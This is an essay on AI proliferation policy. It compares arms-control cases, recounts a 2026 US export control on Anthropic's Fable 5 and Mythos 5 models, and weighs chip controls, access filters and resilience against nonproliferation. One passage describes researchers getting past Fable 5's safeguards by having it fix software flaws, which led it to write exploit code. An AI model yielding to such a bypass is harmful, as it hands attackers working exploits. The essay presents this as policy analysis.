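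The table compares the four cases by three features that make control easier.

| Technology | Scarce input? | Few makers? | Can outsiders see violations? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | No | No | Use, usually; stockpiles, with inspections | A ban that most countries keep |
| Nuclear weapons | Yes, fissile material | Yes | Tests, yes; enrichment, with inspections | Slow spread, no general ban |
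| Bombing of cities | No | No | Yes | No lasting ban |
| Encryption | No | No | Rarely | Governments mostly gave up |

Controls can fail even when violations are visible, as they did with bombing. Lamberth and Scharre argue that this is because countries only give up weapons they don't value very much. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than chemical weapons, but governments agreed to ban only the chemical ones, which had less military value. By this reasoning, a general ban on military AI is unlikely, since many armed forces expect AI to be decisive.

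AI resembles nuclear technology while a few companies train the leading models on scarce chips and host them, but it becomes more like encryption once somebody publishes a trained model.

### The export controls of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of organisations for defensive security work. On 12 June Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, informed the company by letter that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

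The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They essentially asked the model to read some software and fix its flaws. Fable 5 found several flaws and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

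Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested, including its own Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration. If so, the order kept foreigners from getting help that they could have had from a Chinese company. Anthropic had an interest in finding this, and the government denies that it acted carelessly. The Wall Street Journal had reported that Amazon's chief executive took his concerns to the White House. Asked about that report, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of the model's spread, according to S&P Global (2026).

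The government relied on two legal powers, described by the law firm Mayer Brown in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that its product will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' hacking ability gave the department some factual basis for this worry, but the department had never used the regulation to require a licence for every foreigner in the world.

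It is also unclear whether letting someone use a model counts as an export. American law treats giving controlled source code to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's country. But Fable 5 users receive only the model's answers, not its code or its weights (the numbers it learned in training). The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software did not count as an export.

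The government's best reply is that enough access to a model can amount to copying it, because a rival can send it an enormous number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a process called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds by comparing distillation to reverse engineering. Engineers can sometimes work backwards from the version of a program that a computer runs to the source code that people write, but the regulations don't treat giving the runnable version to a foreigner in the United States as an export of the source code. On 23 June an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

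Lawyers at Greenberg Traurig called this the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The Biden administration had written a rule on model weights in January 2025, but the Trump administration abandoned it before it could have any effect.

Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, called the order "cartoonish". He pointed out that the same administration was willing to sell advanced AI chips to China but would not let people in Britain use the best American models. The security researcher Peter Girnus blamed Anthropic for describing its product as a munition until "a government takes you at your word". Both quotations come from Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026). Some European lawmakers called Washington's power over the models a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to build its own models.

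On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Four days later he withdrew the controls on both models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports the terms from a letter seen by Reuters. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. The department kept the right to reimpose the controls.

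Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99 percent of the time. The filter stops harmless programming requests more often too, and passes them to an older model.

The order shows that governments can quickly control AI that a company hosts. A letter to one company made a product unavailable worldwide within hours, which no arms treaty has done. But the order could not affect models that people were already running on their own computers.

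### A voluntary system with a threat behind it

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order that asked developers to let the government examine their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Just Security notes that the order explicitly does not impose mandatory licensing, which would have required statutory authority. But Kessler told Congress that companies now know the government has "tools at our disposal" if they don't take part. At the government's request, OpenAI had by then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to partners whose names it shared with the government.

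The White House finished the details of the framework in August but did not publish them. The threshold for a model to fall under it is classified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), and Fortune (2026) reports that the director of the National Security Agency decides which models meet it. The framework was still secret on 13 October, when Adam Conner described the system as "de facto" licensing in *The Many Open Questions* (2026). Companies that don't know the threshold can't easily plan for it, and voters can't judge whether officials apply it fairly.

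The framework covers only closed models, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which leaves out open-weight models, the only kind that a later letter cannot recall after release. One practical reason to exclude them is that the best open-weight models are Chinese, and their developers would ignore an American review. But if an American company trained an open-weight model as good at hacking as Mythos 5, the case for checking it before release would be stronger than for any closed model.

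### Chips, models, access and uses

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the path to harm into stages: someone develops an AI capability, it spreads, someone uses it, and that use causes an initial harm, which may lead to wider damage. Controls on chips, models and access act on the first two stages.

Lamberth and Scharre think that chip controls can work even if they leak, because a banned developer needs thousands of chips and a smuggler can carry only a few in a suitcase. But better algorithms quickly weaken the controls. From 2012 to 2021, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance at image recognition halved every nine months. At that rate, a model that takes 16,000 chips to train today would take 1,000 in three years. Chip controls therefore do more to hold rivals back from the newest models than to deny them any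 particular capability.

A rival can also rent chips instead of importing them. In November 2026 the United States issued a rule restricting this, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes as closing a way around the limits on shipments. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China and some other countries. It also requires licences for shipments to five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, because of the risk that chips will go on to China. These requirements apply to large customers and data centres, so they are easier to enforce than a rule covering every foreign user of an AI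 system.

Chip controls do little to limit the use of a finished model, because running a model takes far less computing power than training it. A model can therefore be kept scarce only until someone publishes or steals it. In 2023, Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and someone leaked it online within about a week. Keeping a model private also denies it to people who would have used it well.

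Access controls, such as the split between Mythos 5 and Fable 5, are more selective, but the filters they depend on will sometimes fail. Since the June order, Anthropic and several partners have proposed grading such failures by four questions: how much a bypass adds to what a user can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it makes possible, how much work it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could find it. Anthropic says the Amazon technique would score very low on the first question. A public scale backed by the government's own tests would let officials respond in proportion to the severity of each failure.

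Rules about end uses are the closest equivalent to the general purpose criterion. They would cover a model trained mainly to attack hospitals, just as the treaty on blinding lasers covers lasers designed to blind people and not other lasers. But it is unclear how the criterion applies to a general model, because its developer has thousands of purposes and an attacker uses it for a new one. The quantity test doesn't help either. A tonne of nerve agent is evidence of a bad purpose, but attacking a network takes no more of a model than defending it does.

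Compliance is also hard to verify. If a legal weapon differs from an illegal one only in its software, an army can install the illegal version after the inspectors leave. Lamberth and Scharre suggest restricting things that outsiders can see. A treaty could ban all small armed drones, for example, whether or not they use AI.

### Resilience or nonproliferation

The journalist Derek Thompson accepts that AI may affect jobs and growth as slowly as earlier general-purpose technologies did. He is much more worried about its dangers, because models acquire harmful abilities that even their developers don't predict. He thinks this could force the government to adopt "extraordinary" rules that stop companies from selling products the government considers too dangerous.

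Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan answered him in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call a government measure extraordinary to the extent that it restricts people before any harm occurs, falls on companies that aren't directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses the normal lawmaking process. The June order, which came after their essay, meets all three criteria.

They object to nonproliferation mainly because it relies on a single barrier. Nuclear controls required decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and they were enforceable only because bomb-makers need enriched uranium. The methods for building AI, by contrast, are widely known. If some people get past the barrier, a government that insists on keeping it will have to restrict first open-weight models, then access to hosted ones, then perhaps what researchers may publish. And if someone finds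 a much cheaper way to train models, the barrier could fail all at once, with no other defenses in place.

Kapoor and Narayanan would rather strengthen the systems attackers might target. When self-spreading programs began to damage computers across the internet, software companies paid outsiders to report flaws, tested their products automatically and distributed fixes faster. Governments didn't restrict computers. Tools that find flaws far faster than any person have been free to download for years, and defenders have benefited greatly from them. Kapoor and Narayanan want the same effort made to protect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government offices. They admit that the transition was painful for computer security, and that for a time 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites.

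Resilience is politically harder to achieve than restriction, because it requires legislatures to find money and many agencies to cooperate, while a president can restrict a company alone. This helps explain why the American government could switch off Fable 5 in an afternoon but has done much less to make hospitals resilient.

Their proposals for biology are closer to nonproliferation than they suggest. They want companies that make DNA to screen orders and someone to track who can get dangerous materials. Those measures limit who can obtain a technology, in this case synthetic DNA instead of AI. The choice in biology is therefore largely about which technology to restrict, and there are good reasons to start with DNA. It is a physical product, few honest customers need dangerous sequences, and screening orders works whether an attacker got advice from a chatbot or a textbook.

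### What a delay is worth

The best reply to Kapoor and Narayanan is that limiting access gives defenders time, and that societies can't absorb every attack. They concede the first point, at least in the short run. How much that time helps depends on how far attackers lag behind defenders.

Open versions of GPT-3 and the image generator DALL·E appeared 14 and 15 months after the originals, according to Lamberth and Scharre. By December 2026 the best open-weight models were only some months behind the best public models, though further behind the leading companies' unreleased models. Shortly before the June controls, Kapoor and Narayanan put the gap at a few months at most.

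Defenders would have a lead of a few months with each new generation of models, which can be decisive when progress is fast. For example, GPT-6 Astra reliably broke into the Zero Energy network, which GPT-5.6 Sol had failed to breach. If open-weight models are six months behind, anybody will be able to run something like GPT-6 Astra by about the middle of 2027, and companies have until then to use the closed models to find flaws in their own systems.

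The same delay is worth much less in biology. Suppose that defenders can repair half of the exploitable flaws in a country's software every two months. After six months, an eighth are left. Suppose also that better vaccines and cleaner indoor air could halve the expected deaths from an engineered virus, but that this takes five years. After six months, 93 percent of the expected deaths remain. (Both rates are invented, but vaccine factories certainly take longer to build than software repairs.)

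A pandemic is the clearest case of an attack that a society can't simply absorb and learn from, so Kapoor and Narayanan's comparison with early internet attacks, which mostly cost money, is not very reassuring. But a pandemic is also the threat against which a short delay helps least. Biology needs limits that last for years, and the limits most likely to last are on physical things such as DNA orders and laboratory materials. Filters on hosted models can add to these. Developers of open-weight models could try to remove the dangerous knowledge before release, although Bernardi and colleagues warn that this may also hinder students and scientists who are trying to fight disease.

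For software, much depends on who gets early access. The large technology companies that got Mythos first can send repairs to hundreds of millions of people automatically. A hospital with old equipment and no security staff may not install those repairs for a year. By then an attacker could have an open-weight model that finds the same flaws, so delaying wider release protects the hospital only if somebody pays to have the repairs installed in time.
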